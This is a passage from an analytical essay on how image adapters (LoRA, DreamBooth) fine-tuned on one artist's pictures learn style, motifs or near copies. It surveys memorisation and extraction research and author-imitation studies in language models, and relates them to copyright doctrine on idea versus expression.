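This formula has no term that distinguishes style from content, or protected expression from what copyright leaves free. A familiar way of shading, a familiar face and a familiar arrangement of trees can all help the network predict the noise. The squared error is added up over the whole picture, so a wash of colour across the background may well count for more than a small, distinctive face, regardless of how a court would treat either.

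DreamBooth, the technique behind the Mengert model, can add a second term to the loss. This term trains the model on ordinary pictures of the same general kind, made by the original base model, to help it keep the ability to produce them. It does not identify which features of the artist's pictures are style. Newer models such as Flux use a related method called flow matching, whose loss is also a squared prediction error with no term for style.

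### The weights an adapter adds

A LoRA adapter keeps the same loss and restricts which numbers training may change. If W is one of the base model's weight matrices, with m rows and n columns, the adapted matrix is

W' = W + (α/r)BA

B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The trainer chooses r, called the rank, and α, which sets the strength of the change. Training adjusts only A and B. One of them normally starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes that matrix.

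*CLASP* (Gromski, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) adapts layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the largest of which are 1280 by 1280 matrices with 1,638,400 numbers each. At rank 16, B and A hold 20,480 numbers each, so the adapter adds 40,960 numbers to such a layer, or 2.5% of the original. The product BA is also a 1280 by 1280 matrix, but A reduces the layer's 1,280 inputs to 16 numbers, and B spreads those 16 over the 1,280 outputs. The adapter can therefore change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions, and nothing in the formula assigns some of them to brushwork and others to faces.

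A LoRA adapter is small compared with its base model, but not compared with the works it is trained on. Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024), in *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, trained rank-16 adapters on 15 paintings at a time, and each adapter had 5,984,256 numbers, or about 400,000 per painting. Much of this capacity may be redundant. Shah, Ruiz and colleagues (2023), in *ZipLoRA*, set the smallest 90% of the entries in the update BA to zero and found the model's performance unaffected. Even so, we cannot rule out from the parameter count that an adapter has learned particulars of individual pictures as well as general features.

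Users can also adjust an adapter's strength by scaling its update when they generate an image. In one *CLASP* test covering seven objects and three styles, raising the multiplier from 0.3 to 0.9 increased average similarity to the reference pictures from 0.57 to 0.66, while agreement with the prompt fell from 77.5 to 70.4. Two people using the same file can therefore get images that resemble the artist's pictures to different degrees.

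### Captions and the trigger word

Apart from choosing the pictures, the trainer influences what the adapter learns mainly through the captions. Each caption usually includes a trigger word, often an invented string, which users later type to get the artist's style. The network can use the whole caption to predict the noise, so if a caption mentions a red coat, the base model can already roughly predict the coat and the adapter has less to learn about it. If the coat is in most of the pictures and no caption mentions it, the adapter has to learn the coat, and the trigger word is the only word that reliably appears with it.

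Gromski and colleagues tested this on objects. The captions for all six pictures of a backpack originally included the word "red". After training on those captions, the prompt "a photo of backpack" produced a grey backpack, because the colour was still tied to the word "red". Once they removed the word from the captions, the adapter learned the colour. Similarity to the reference pictures rose by 0.054 for the backpack and by 0.124 for a toy duck whose captions had all included "yellow rubber". It hardly changed for a cat described as fluffy in only one caption in five, or for seven concepts whose captions had never included such an attribute. This pattern fits the explanation, but the comparison rests on very few objects and a single training run, and none of the altered captions described an artist's work.

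Tools for trainers use the same principle. *IntentTuner* (2024) describes a user who wants the phrase "superhero landing" to produce a particular crouching pose. The software deletes the description of the crouch from the captions so that the model associates the pose with the phrase. If the user wants to be able to change a feature later, the software describes it in detail in the captions instead. But in *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization* (2023), models whose training captions had no descriptive tags responded poorly to prompts.

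So whoever captions an illustrator's works helps decide what the model treats as her style. Careful captions only partly solve the problem, because words are much less specific than pictures. "A princess in a forest" accounts for the princess and the trees, but not for the shape of the princess's eyes, the tilt of her head or the way the branches frame her. If the illustrator repeats these choices, the adapter can associate them with the trigger word, along with her shading.

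Hu (2026) explains in *Abstract-LoRA* that a model trained on one example may confuse that picture's incidental content with its style, whereas with five to ten examples it can average out the content of individual pictures. But averaging removes only what differs from picture to picture. A character who appears in 25 of 32 illustrations will remain, and so will a favourite composition. The adapter may therefore learn some protected expression as part of the style.

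Engineers call the unwanted part content leakage. *CLeaR* (2026) defines it as objects, layouts or semantics from a style reference appearing in the output. For example, Shah and colleagues trained an adapter on one watercolour to teach it the watercolour style, but the painting's cliff appeared in the background of every picture they made with it.

Filtering out the leaked content also tends to damage the style, a trade-off that *CLeaR* calls the "leakage-degradation dilemma". *Disentangled Stylized Image Generation via IP-Cross-Attention Rearrangement* (2026) traces leakage to entangled attributes in the model's latent space. Both papers propose ways to reduce leakage, but mainly for systems that take a reference image during generation. A trained adapter gives its user fewer chances to intervene.

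### Attempts to find style inside the network

*Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA* (2024) describes a method that largely separates style from content in SDXL, a larger successor to the original Stable Diffusion. The method, B-LoRA, trains an adapter on a single picture in just two of the network's blocks, which are groups of layers. One block mostly affects content and the other mostly affects style, so a user can load only the adapter weights for the style block.

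Researchers identify such blocks by giving one block a different prompt from all the others. Hu gave most of SDXL the prompt "a woman taking a selfie in a plain background" and changed "woman" to "man" in one block. The person changed but the background did not, so that block evidently handles the subject. Changing "plain" to "complex" in another block altered only the background. B-LoRA had not adapted a block for backgrounds, which explains why it handled them badly.

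When Hu adapted the background block as well, the output preserved the layout of the content picture better, but the colours of the style picture weakened. In scenes with complicated architecture, the content score rose from 0.389 to 0.543 and the style score fell from 0.919 to 0.872. Doubling the strength of the style weights distorted the content. Hu recovered most of the lost style by training another adapter on an abstract picture made only of square blocks in the style image's main colours. This repair is sensible, but it assumes that style includes those colours and their proportions.

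Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SplitFlux*, looked for the same division in Flux, which has 57 blocks. They generated 100 images for each kind of prompt. Changing the named object in blocks 20 to 29 changed the object in the output every time, while changing it in blocks 30 to 57 never did. Changing the style changed the output's style 0% of the time in the earlier group of blocks and 95% of the time in the later group.

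The style prompts behind these figures differed only in the colour of an object, so the experiment shows only that Flux handles what a thing is before it handles what colour it is. It doesn't show where Flux handles brushwork, line or the proportions of a face. Yang and colleagues also found that the boundary between content and style was blurred when they trained adapters. Leaving out blocks 30 to 32 damaged the identity and structure of the subject, and adding them back brought in more of the style, so they limited the rank of the adapter in blocks 30 and 31.

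A vision-language model compared the modified method with three others on 40 pictures. For content, it chose the modified method 67.5% of the time, an ordinary adapter on Flux 17.5% and B-LoRA 0%. For style, it chose the modified method 44% of the time and the ordinary adapter 36.5%. The method is therefore considerably better at extracting a subject than a style.

Other successors to B-LoRA report similar difficulties. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) finds B-LoRA's division too coarse to recover a subject's unstylised appearance, and spreads content and style over more blocks. *AnyStyle* (2026) notes that the coarse division often lets the subject leak, and adapts only layers that seem better suited to style. *ConsisLoRA* (2025) first trains an adapter on a picture's content, then holds it fixed while training another for the style. When training the style adapter, it also has the network predict the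 clean picture instead of the noise.

*CRAFT-LoRA* (2026) notes that pre-trained diffusion models do not explicitly support a clear separation between style and content, and retrains the base model on 100 contrasting pairs of pictures to encourage one. The resulting separation depends on what the people who chose the pairs regarded as style, and different pairs might produce a different separation.

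ZipLoRA instead merges an adapter for a subject with an adapter for a style. Simply adding the two updates works badly when their columns point in similar directions, because they interfere with each other. Shah and colleagues learn a multiplier for each column that reduces this overlap while preserving what each adapter can do alone. In their user study, which collected 360 responses per comparison, participants preferred ZipLoRA to simple addition 82.7% of the time and to training on the subject and style together 71.1% of the time. But the method can only merge what the two adapters have already learned, so it could not remove the cliff that the watercolour adapter had learned as part of the style.

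To protect artists from imitation, Tang and colleagues investigated which parts of an image model represent style. They studied the 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which relate parts of the picture to words in the prompt. Using prompts that paired five ordinary subjects with the names of 30 artists, they measured how strongly each layer responded to the subject and to the name. The middle layers responded more to the name. A comparison with features from CSD, a separate model that measures style similarity, showed the same pattern.

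They then used the four layers with the widest gap to compute tiny changes to an artist's pictures that would spoil fine-tuning. The CSD similarity between the imitations and the artist's work fell from 0.28 to 0.23. Using only the most sensitive layer gave 0.25, and using five middle layers gave 0.24, so the choice of layers made little difference. The measure looks unreliable here, because four of the five competing protection methods scored higher than unprotected pictures, which taken literally would mean that they improved the imitation. The experiment also uses an artist's name to represent style, although "Claude Monet" is associated with ponds and haystacks as well as a way of applying paint.

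Liu and colleagues found less information about style in the cross-attention weights than in the weights of other layers. They trained thousands of adapters on paintings by 140 artists and measured how well the weights from each type of layer grouped the adapters by artist. Cross-attention scored 67.3%, where 100% is perfect. Self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to each other, scored 94.8%, and feedforward layers, which process each position separately, scored 96.5%.

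The two results are compatible, because Tang and colleagues compared cross-attention layers only with each other, using famous names that the base model had already learned. Liu and colleagues used random trigger words, which they think made cross-attention less likely to capture a consistent style. Their scores also show only that the weights differ by artist, and some of that difference might come from subject matter, such as the ponds in Monet's paintings. None of this work has found weights that contain only an artist's way of painting.

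### Learning a style without having seen paintings

The base model may also have learned from the same artist already. *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion, without fine-tuning, for artwork by each of 70 artists, and compared the results with real pictures found by searching for the artists' names. For 63 of the 70, the real pictures were significantly closer to the imitations of that artist than to imitations of the others. When the researchers assigned the real pictures to artists at random, an average of 16 artists passed the same test. An adapter for one of these artists may therefore succeed partly because of pictures that its trainer never used.

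In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) removed this possibility as far as they could. They trained a base model only on photographs, about 9.1 million of them, after filtering out those whose captions or appearance suggested art. In a sample of 10,000 pictures checked by hand, the share containing some kind of art had fallen from 3.15% to about 0.7%. The remaining art was mostly sculptures, logos and installations, and the sample contained no paintings. Instead of the usual text encoder, CLIP, which was trained on pictures as well as words, they used one trained on text alone.

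They then trained adapters for 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist, about 22 on average. Each caption described the painting's content and ended with a trigger phrase for the style. Their loss had two parts. The "style loss" is the ordinary noise-prediction loss. The "content loss" compares the adapted model with the original when the trigger phrase is absent, which keeps the adapter from changing those images. This loss does not prevent the adapter from associating a recurring subject with the trigger phrase.

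In a study with 42 participants, 76.2% of choices favoured the style of the adapters on the photograph-based model over that of Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. For restyling an existing picture, participants rated these adapters about equal to the same kind of adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on an estimated 191 million or more images containing art. But they chose the photograph-based model only 31.5% of the time over StyleAligned, another style-imitation method, running on Stable Diffusion, so previous exposure to art still helps some methods.

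Ren and colleagues also estimated which training pictures contributed most to particular outputs. For an image in the manner of Picasso, the top five all came from the small set of his paintings, but for images in the manner of Matisse and Lichtenstein, they were all photographs. These estimates are approximate, but the pattern is plausible, because a model can learn what a street or a face looks like from photographs and how to paint it from the artist's pictures.

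So a few dozen works can provide nearly everything painterly in an imitation, and the rest can come from pictures of the ordinary world. This weakens the argument that imitating an artist's style requires a base model trained on a lot of other people's art. It also limits what artists can gain by keeping their work out of base models' training data, since anyone with 20 of their paintings can add the style afterwards by fine-tuning.

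The experiment does not show how much of what the adapters learned was style rather than subject matter. Ren and colleagues chose each artist's paintings for consistency in colour, brushwork and content, so the training images shared recurring subjects as well as a style. A harder test would train an adapter on one artist's landscapes and prompt it for portraits.

### How many pictures imitation takes

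Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many of an artist's pictures a base model needs in its original training data before it can imitate the artist. They compared artists within existing models, because the direct method of training many models with different numbers of pictures would cost millions of dollars. For two sets of 400 artists, they estimated how many of each artist's pictures were in the data, generated 1,000 images per artist, and measured how similar these were in style to the originals. They then ordered the artists by number of pictures and looked for the point where similarity jumped.

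| Base model | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 112 pictures | 198 pictures |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 185 pictures | 241 pictures |

The thresholds for faces were higher, between 234 and 527. Verma and colleagues summarise the range as 200 to 600 and conclude that the models cannot imitate anything that appears fewer than 200 times. However, three of their four thresholds for art are below 200. An art expert who rated images for 20 artists agreed with the classical threshold in 95% of cases, which is encouraging but is only one person's judgement.

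The method assumes that every picture of an artist's work contributes equally and that artists with many pictures are otherwise comparable to artists with few. It also counts only pictures whose captions name the artist. The model imitated Gustav Adolf Mossa well even though the count found only 19 of his pictures, apparently because another 15,850 were captioned just "Mossa". An artist whose work circulates under a nickname, or without any name, could appear to be below the threshold but actually be well above it.

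Verma and colleagues define imitation as producing something recognisable as the artist's style, and distinguish it from memorising a particular picture. A threshold for recognisable style is therefore little help in judging whether an output contains protected expression. They go too far in suggesting that the threshold could provide an empirical basis for copyright claims, with claims less likely to be true when an artist falls below it.

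The figures also don't apply to adapters, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge. In the original training data, 112 pictures are about one in 20 million, but in fine-tuning the artist's pictures may be the whole dataset, and the model trains on them repeatedly. Shah and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on one picture for 1,000 steps, and it learned to reproduce that picture's painting style, lighting and colours in pictures of other things. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did much worse with similar training, so the number of pictures needed also depends on the base model. Kalu's 32 illustrations were fewer than a third of the lowest threshold in the table, but Sobel still saw a shared aesthetic in the results.

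## When a fine-tuned model reproduces particular works

A model that has learned an artist's general style may also be able to reproduce one of her pictures almost exactly. Engineers say a model has memorised a training example if it can output a near copy. Researchers disagree about how close the copy has to be, so the memorisation rates they report are hard to compare.

### Detecting a near copy

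The simplest method compares two pictures pixel by pixel. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used the distance

ℓ₂(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are matching pixel values in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. They counted a training picture as extracted if an output came within 0.15 of it. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

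This measure is strict, so shifting a copy sideways could be enough to hide it. It can also produce false alarms when pictures are plain. On a collection of tiny images, a limit of just 0.05 caught mostly blue skies and green landscapes that happened to look alike. Some researchers therefore check whether an output is unusually close to one training picture compared with the rest. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) counts an output as a copy when its distance to the nearest training picture is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. That rule would miss a copy if the artist had made two nearly identical versions of the picture.

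Most studies of fine-tuning use SSCD, a neural network built to detect copied images. It converts each image into a list of numbers and scores how closely two lists match, with 1 as a perfect match. In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024) count an extraction as successful above 0.7 by a strict standard and above 0.6 by a loose one. In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) take a score of around 0.5 to mean that memorisation is unlikely.

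A similarity score for the whole picture can miss a copied part. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023) found that Stable Diffusion could piece together foreground and background objects from its training pictures, and that sometimes an object was recognisably the same although its pixels did not match. An artist's character in a new setting could escape detection in this way, even though copying one recognisable creative element may be enough to infringe under the European test. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (Chen, Vice and colleagues, 2026) detected copying better by combining comparisons of small patches, overall meaning and texture than by using any one of them alone.

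People can also inspect the pictures, which is slow but catches some copies that similarity scores miss. None of these methods tests for protected expression. Two pictures can score highly because they share an ordinary composition, and a copied face may hardly affect the score.

### Copying by base models

Nasr and colleagues searched for copies of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, where they were most likely to find them. They generated 500 images from each picture's caption, 175 million in all. Different random noise normally produces different images, so they flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 outputs were nearly identical, then compared those outputs with the training pictures. They found 94 extracted pictures under the 0.15 limit, or about one for every 3,700 captions, and checking by eye raised the total to 109. More than half were photographs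 of a recognisable person, and most of the others were products, logos or posters. The extracted pictures had usually appeared in the training data at least 100 times.

Imagen, a larger Google model, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures tested. That rate is much higher than Stable Diffusion's, but the comparison is uneven because the Imagen test covered only the very top of the list. A test on unusual pictures is more informative: Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, and those 3 had each appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

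*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that these early methods relied on outside help, such as known captions or a training set that researchers could search. The totals are therefore a minimum. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) traces much of the copying to a few components in the attention layers. Suppressing them reduced copying in the original Stable Diffusion and in a version the researchers had fine-tuned on 2,500 pictures for 500 passes.

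### Why small training sets lead to copying

The training loss itself favours copying. Suppose a network reached the lowest possible loss on N training pictures with latents z⁽¹⁾ to z⁽ᴺ⁾. Given a noisy latent z_t, its best guess at the clean picture would be a weighted average of the training pictures, in which picture n has a weight proportional to

exp( −‖z_t − √ᾱ_t · z⁽ⁿ⁾‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ_t) )

Training pictures closer to the noisy latent get more weight. As the noise shrinks, the closest picture gets nearly all the weight, and the process ends on that picture. Gu and colleagues conclude that a perfectly trained diffusion model could output only its training pictures. Real models produce new pictures because they fall short of this optimum.

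Models tend to copy more of their training images when they have fewer images to learn from. Gu and colleagues found no copies in the output of a model trained on 50,000 tiny images. When they trained on 1,000 images for ten times the usual number of passes, more than 90% of outputs were copies.

They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs of ten kinds of object. They trained some models with the caption "a picture" for every photograph and others with captions that named the object. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were copies.

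| Fine-tuning method | 500 pictures, same caption | 500 pictures, object named | 1,000 pictures, object named |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| LoRA, rank 1,024 | 0.20 | 2.07 | 0.00 |
| Full fine-tuning | 20.63 | 38.79 | 10.67 |

LoRA adapters copied far less than fully fine-tuned models, even at a rank much higher than the 16 used in several of the style experiments. But copying rises steeply as the training set shrinks. With 400 pictures and the object named, the rank-256 adapter's copying rate was 5.22%, about twenty times its rate with 500. A typical single-artist corpus is even smaller, so the zeros in the table do not show that an adapter trained on one is safe.

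### Adapters trained on one artist

Few studies have directly measured single-artist adapters. The closest measurements come from Wu and colleagues, who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 10 pictures by each of 20 artists from the WikiArt collection. They used both DreamBooth, which changes the base model's weights, and LoRA at rank 64. Training ran for 2,000 steps, so each picture was used about 200 times, with the same caption for all of an artist's pictures.

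They then tried to recover the pictures. For each artist they generated 500 images, grouped similar ones together and kept the most typical image from each of 10 groups. They also developed a stronger method, FineXtract, which compares the noise predictions of the base model and the fine-tuned model and exaggerates the difference. In its simplest form, the prediction used to generate an image is

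ε = ε_new + (w − 1)(ε_new − ε_base)

where w is greater than 1. The difference between the two predictions reflects what fine-tuning added, so exaggerating it pushes the image towards the fine-tuning pictures. Anyone who has both the adapter and the base model can do this.

| Share of training pictures recovered | DreamBooth, above 0.7 | DreamBooth, above 0.6 | LoRA, above 0.7 | LoRA, above 0.6 |
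|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without guidance | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt with standard guidance | 3% | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| FineXtract | 6% | 22% | 1% | 5% |

The middle row is closest to ordinary use because it uses standard guidance, a common setting that makes outputs follow the prompt more closely. In that row, adapters produced almost no near copies. Even the targeted attack recovered only about 2 of the 200 pictures from the adapters at the strict threshold, and about 10 at the loose one. Wu and colleagues report extracting about 20% of the training data in most cases, but for artists, only DreamBooth at the loose threshold matches that figure.

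The higher figures, for DreamBooth, are more relevant to the Mengert model. But Kalu used 32 pictures instead of 10, and Wu and colleagues found that extraction became harder as the number of pictures grew. Some of their pictures may also have been easier to recover because their artists included Monet and Leonardo da Vinci, whose paintings had probably appeared many times in Stable Diffusion's original training data.

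Adapters trained on objects reproduced more of their training pictures than adapters trained on artists' work. When adapters were trained on four to six photographs of a single object, FineXtract recovered 4% of the pictures at the strict threshold and 18% at the loose one. Wu and colleagues also tested 10 fine-tuned models published on Hugging Face, each trained on between 5 and 138 pictures. For the adapters among them, the rates at the same two thresholds were 2% and 11%. The sample is very small, but it suggests that the laboratory results are not unusually high.

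### What raises and lowers copying

Yu and colleagues showed that a LoRA adapter can copy heavily if some training pictures are repeated. They repeated 50 pictures 50 times in each training set and compared the outputs with those pictures. Average SSCD similarity ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across three datasets and two base models. For a set of about 1,000 art images, it was 0.83 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.79 on SDXL. These averages are all above the threshold Wu and colleagues used for a strict success.

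On Stable Diffusion 1.5, removing near-duplicates before training reduced the similarity from 0.93 to 0.53 for faces, but only from 0.83 to 0.71 for the art images. The art result does not fit well with Yu and colleagues' description of memorisation in adapters as relatively weak under standard training. The removal may have missed some near-duplicates, or the art images may be easier to memorise.

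Repetition alone doesn't explain the difference between these adapters and the single-artist ones, which were trained on each picture about 200 times but rarely copied. The captions may be part of the reason, although the datasets and training settings also differed. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) found that captions matter about as much to copying as duplicated pictures do. An earlier version, *Understanding Data Replication in Diffusion Models* (2023), reports that repeating a picture with its caption contributed to memorisation, while repeating the picture alone made no difference or reduced it.

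When a caption belongs to only one picture, a model can learn to reproduce that picture from it. Gu and colleagues gave each of their 50,000 tiny images a unique label, and the share of the model's outputs that were copies rose from zero to more than 65%, although the labels carried no information about the images. In *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 pictures and reduced replication by about 32% by cutting the captions to five general words.

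Captioning therefore involves a trade-off for anyone who wants an adapter to learn only an artist's style. Detailed captions help keep recurring subjects out of the learned style, but they also make it easier to call up a particular picture with a prompt. Using the same caption for every picture makes this harder, but the adapter is then more likely to learn the recurring subjects as part of the style. No study has measured both effects on the same artist's work.

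Longer training also increases copying. In an experiment described in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 and tracked its loss on pictures they had held back. Early in training, at step 8,192, the outputs were about as varied as the training set. By step 262,144, their similarity to the nearest training picture had doubled. A trainer can stop when the loss on held-back pictures diverges from the training loss. This is harder with 20 pictures, because holding some back leaves even fewer to train on.

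In experiments on language models, memorisation increased with the rank of the adapter. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025), adapters of rank 4 memorised almost none of a set of medical records, while adapters of rank 1,024 memorised nearly half of the records that appeared ten times. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that the effect levelled off at around rank 50, but it measured how easily a statistical test could identify texts from the training data, rather than whether the model copied them.

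Yu and colleagues also tried to remove the copying from a finished adapter without seeing its training pictures. They split the update BA into separate channels, each of which turns one input direction, vᵢ, into one output direction, uᵢ. They then scored each channel as

aᵢ = ‖P_L uᵢ‖² · ‖P_R vᵢ‖²

where P_L and P_R project the two directions onto the main directions of the base model's own weights. A score near 1 means that the channel mostly reuses what the base model already does, and a score near 0 means that it adds something foreign to it. Removing the low-scoring channels reduced similarity for the art images from 0.83 to 0.49 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the outputs followed their prompts slightly better than before.

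This looks like a way to separate general learning from copying, but the main tests measured only how well the outputs matched the prompt and how attractive they were generally, not whether they kept the artist's style. A filter that pulls an adapter back towards the base model should reduce copying, but it might also remove what is distinctive about the artist.

### Models fine-tuned on one author

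Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave three AI models the same instructions and sample passages. For 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on each author's complete works. They split the books into short passages, had a model describe what happened in each, and trained GPT-4o to write the passage from the description. They left out of the training data the original passages that the human writers had been asked to emulate.

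The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI imitations without knowing which was which. The writers strongly preferred the human versions to those from models that had only been prompted, but fine-tuning reversed this preference. According to the statistical model, the writers would choose the fine-tuned version 74% of the time for faithfulness to the author's style and 58% of the time for quality. For general readers, the figures were 80% and 70%. The amount of text an author had written made little difference, and the median cost per author was $81.

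The researchers found no verbatim copying from the training data. They also compared each output with the author's original passage using ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many words two texts share in the same order. The scores were between 0.16 and 0.23, which indicates little overlap in wording. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a follow-up study, calls the result "style extraction".

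This is good evidence that a model can imitate an author convincingly without copying her sentences. It is weaker evidence that the models could not copy, because the comparison used only one output per author, 30 in all. ROUGE-L would also miss a borrowed character or plot, which copyright may protect.

### Recalling whole books

Two of the same researchers later took part in a much more thorough search for copying. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on the similar task of expanding plot summaries into full passages. They then tested the models on 81 copyrighted books, by 47 authors, that were not in the fine-tuning data. For each passage they generated 100 outputs, and they measured how much of the book appeared in matching runs of at least five words, ignoring phrases already in the prompt.

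Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of a book on average by this measure, in runs of no more than 26 words. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35% when tested on another book by the author they had been trained on. The share reached 85–90% for the most affected books, and the longest runs exceeded 460 words.

The averages exaggerate how much serious copying there was. In the tests on the same author, about 90% of the matched words came in runs of five to nine words, and less than 2% came in runs of 50 or more. Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* was one exception. Runs of at least 50 words in GPT-4o's outputs covered 69% of the book.

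The copied text came mainly from the models' original training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models only on Haruki Murakami's novels, and those models also reproduced books by more than 30 unrelated authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels had much the same effect on recall of *The Handmaid's Tale*, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. Fine-tuning apparently restored access to text that the companies' safety training had suppressed. The more popular a book was, the more of it the models tended to reproduce.

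A near copy from a fine-tuned model therefore doesn't prove that the work was in the fine-tuning data. This also applies to image adapters, since Stable Diffusion had memorised some pictures before any fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that training an image adapter on one artist's work makes the model reproduce memorised pictures by other artists on anything like this scale.

Users may also get copied text without asking for it. About 40% of GPT-4o's matching runs of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one in the prompt. Someone who wants only an author's style could receive the author's own sentences and have no easy way to recognise them.

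With image models, whether a copy appears can depend on the prompt. Wu and colleagues tested this on DreamBooth models of four artists. At the loose threshold, they recovered 35% of the training pictures with the full training caption, 15% with a three-word approximation worked out from the weights, and none with an empty prompt. The same file can thus give one user a new picture in the artist's style and another user a near copy of a picture the artist has already sold. Anyone judging the outputs has to compare each one with the artist's works, because an adapter that has produced a batch of original-looking pictures may still be able to copy, and one near copy does not make the rest copies. Whether the file itself counts as a copy is a separate legal question.

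## Where learned features fall between idea and expression

An adapter trained on one artist's pictures can reproduce anything from her choice of watercolour to almost an entire illustration. Copyright is generally more likely to protect more specific features, but an adapter learns whatever recurs in the pictures and helps it predict the noise added during training, whether that feature is specific or general. It may learn a character who appears in most of the pictures as readily as a palette.

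### From palette to particular picture

Adapters pick up medium and palette easily. Shah and colleagues trained one on a single watercolour, and it could produce watercolour images of other subjects. American copyright is very unlikely to protect either feature alone, even when it identifies the artist at once. Sobel cites a description of Piet Mondrian's mature style as simple combinations of straight lines, right angles, primary colours, black, white and grey. Anyone may use every item on that list, even though many people would recognise a Mondrian from it.

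Line and brushwork are harder to classify as idea or expression. Hollie Mengert recognised her brush textures in the output of the model trained on her work, so fine-tuning can imitate them to some extent. *Baker v. Selden* left "modes of drawing" free for anyone to use, but each line is also part of a particular picture. The *Steinberg* court counted a sketchy line among the similarities, and British judges counted brushstrokes in *Designers Guild*. In both cases the two works also had similar layouts, so line and brushwork can strengthen a claim about a particular picture but probably can't support one alone.

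Lighting can also fall between idea and expression. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two photographers who take pictures of the same person. Neither owns how the person looks, but an original composition, or a photographer's choices of lighting and exposure, might be protected expression. That protection would cover the lighting as part of a particular photograph, not the technique of lighting every subject from a low window on the left.

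An adapter can also learn habits of composition, such as a small figure beneath overhanging branches, especially if the captions don't mention them. Courts give weight to layout when the match is detailed. In *Leibovitz v. Paramount* (1998), a film advertisement repeated the pose, skin tone, hand position and ring from Annie Leibovitz's photograph of a nude, pregnant woman. Sobel treats this as an easy case of apparent infringement, although the film company won because its picture was a parody and therefore fair use. A layout loose enough to suit 30 different subjects is closer to a rule of thumb about placement.

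A recurring motif is an object the artist keeps returning to, such as a moon with a face. Adapters can reproduce motifs even when nobody wants them to, as happened with the cliff from that watercolour. American courts set aside *scènes à faire*, elements so common in a type of work that nobody can own them. *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure from the software case *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), in which the court separates a work into levels of abstraction, filters out the unoriginal material and compares what is left. The filtering would remove the idea of a moon with a face but might leave an unusual drawing of one.

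Copyright can protect a distinctive combination of elements even if anyone may use each element alone, but that protection may be narrow. In *Satava v. Lowry* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that a maker of glass jellyfish sculptures could stop only virtually identical copies. An adapter tends to reproduce combinations because features that occur together in the training pictures help predict one another.

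American courts look beyond a single work mainly in cases about characters. An adapter can learn a character's face and costume and then draw her in scenes the artist never made. The artist may not need a long series to have a claim. In *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate* (2014), Judge Posner wrote that Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson were distinctive, and therefore copyrightable, from the outset.

A near copy of a particular picture is the easiest case legally, but in tests so far, adapters trained on one artist's work have rarely produced near copies.

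### Five outputs from one adapter

Suppose an illustrator has made 40 pictures and owns the copyright in all of them. Fifteen show Pim, a fox postman with a torn ear, a patched blue coat and a brass whistle. Six others show a cottage in snow, with a path rising from the lower left, a bent tree over the roof and one lit window. A stranger trains an adapter on all 40 and says so, which settles copying in fact. He then generates five images:

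1. a harbour, which she has never drawn, in her palette and line;
2. a cottage in snow with her usual path, tree and window;
3. Pim rowing a boat, which he does in none of her pictures;
4. a scene with a staircase of books, a moon with a keyhole and a house shaped like a teapot, each from a different illustration;
5. a near copy of her picture of Pim delivering a letter at night.

The table gives the likely results under three methods, leaving fair use aside. The last column applies Buccafusco's proposed rule that a defendant infringes only by copying both form and subject.

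| Output | Compared with one work | Compared with her works together | Form and subject both copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Very weak claim | Weak claim | No |
| Cottage | Depends on the closest match | Stronger claim | Subject yes, form uncertain |
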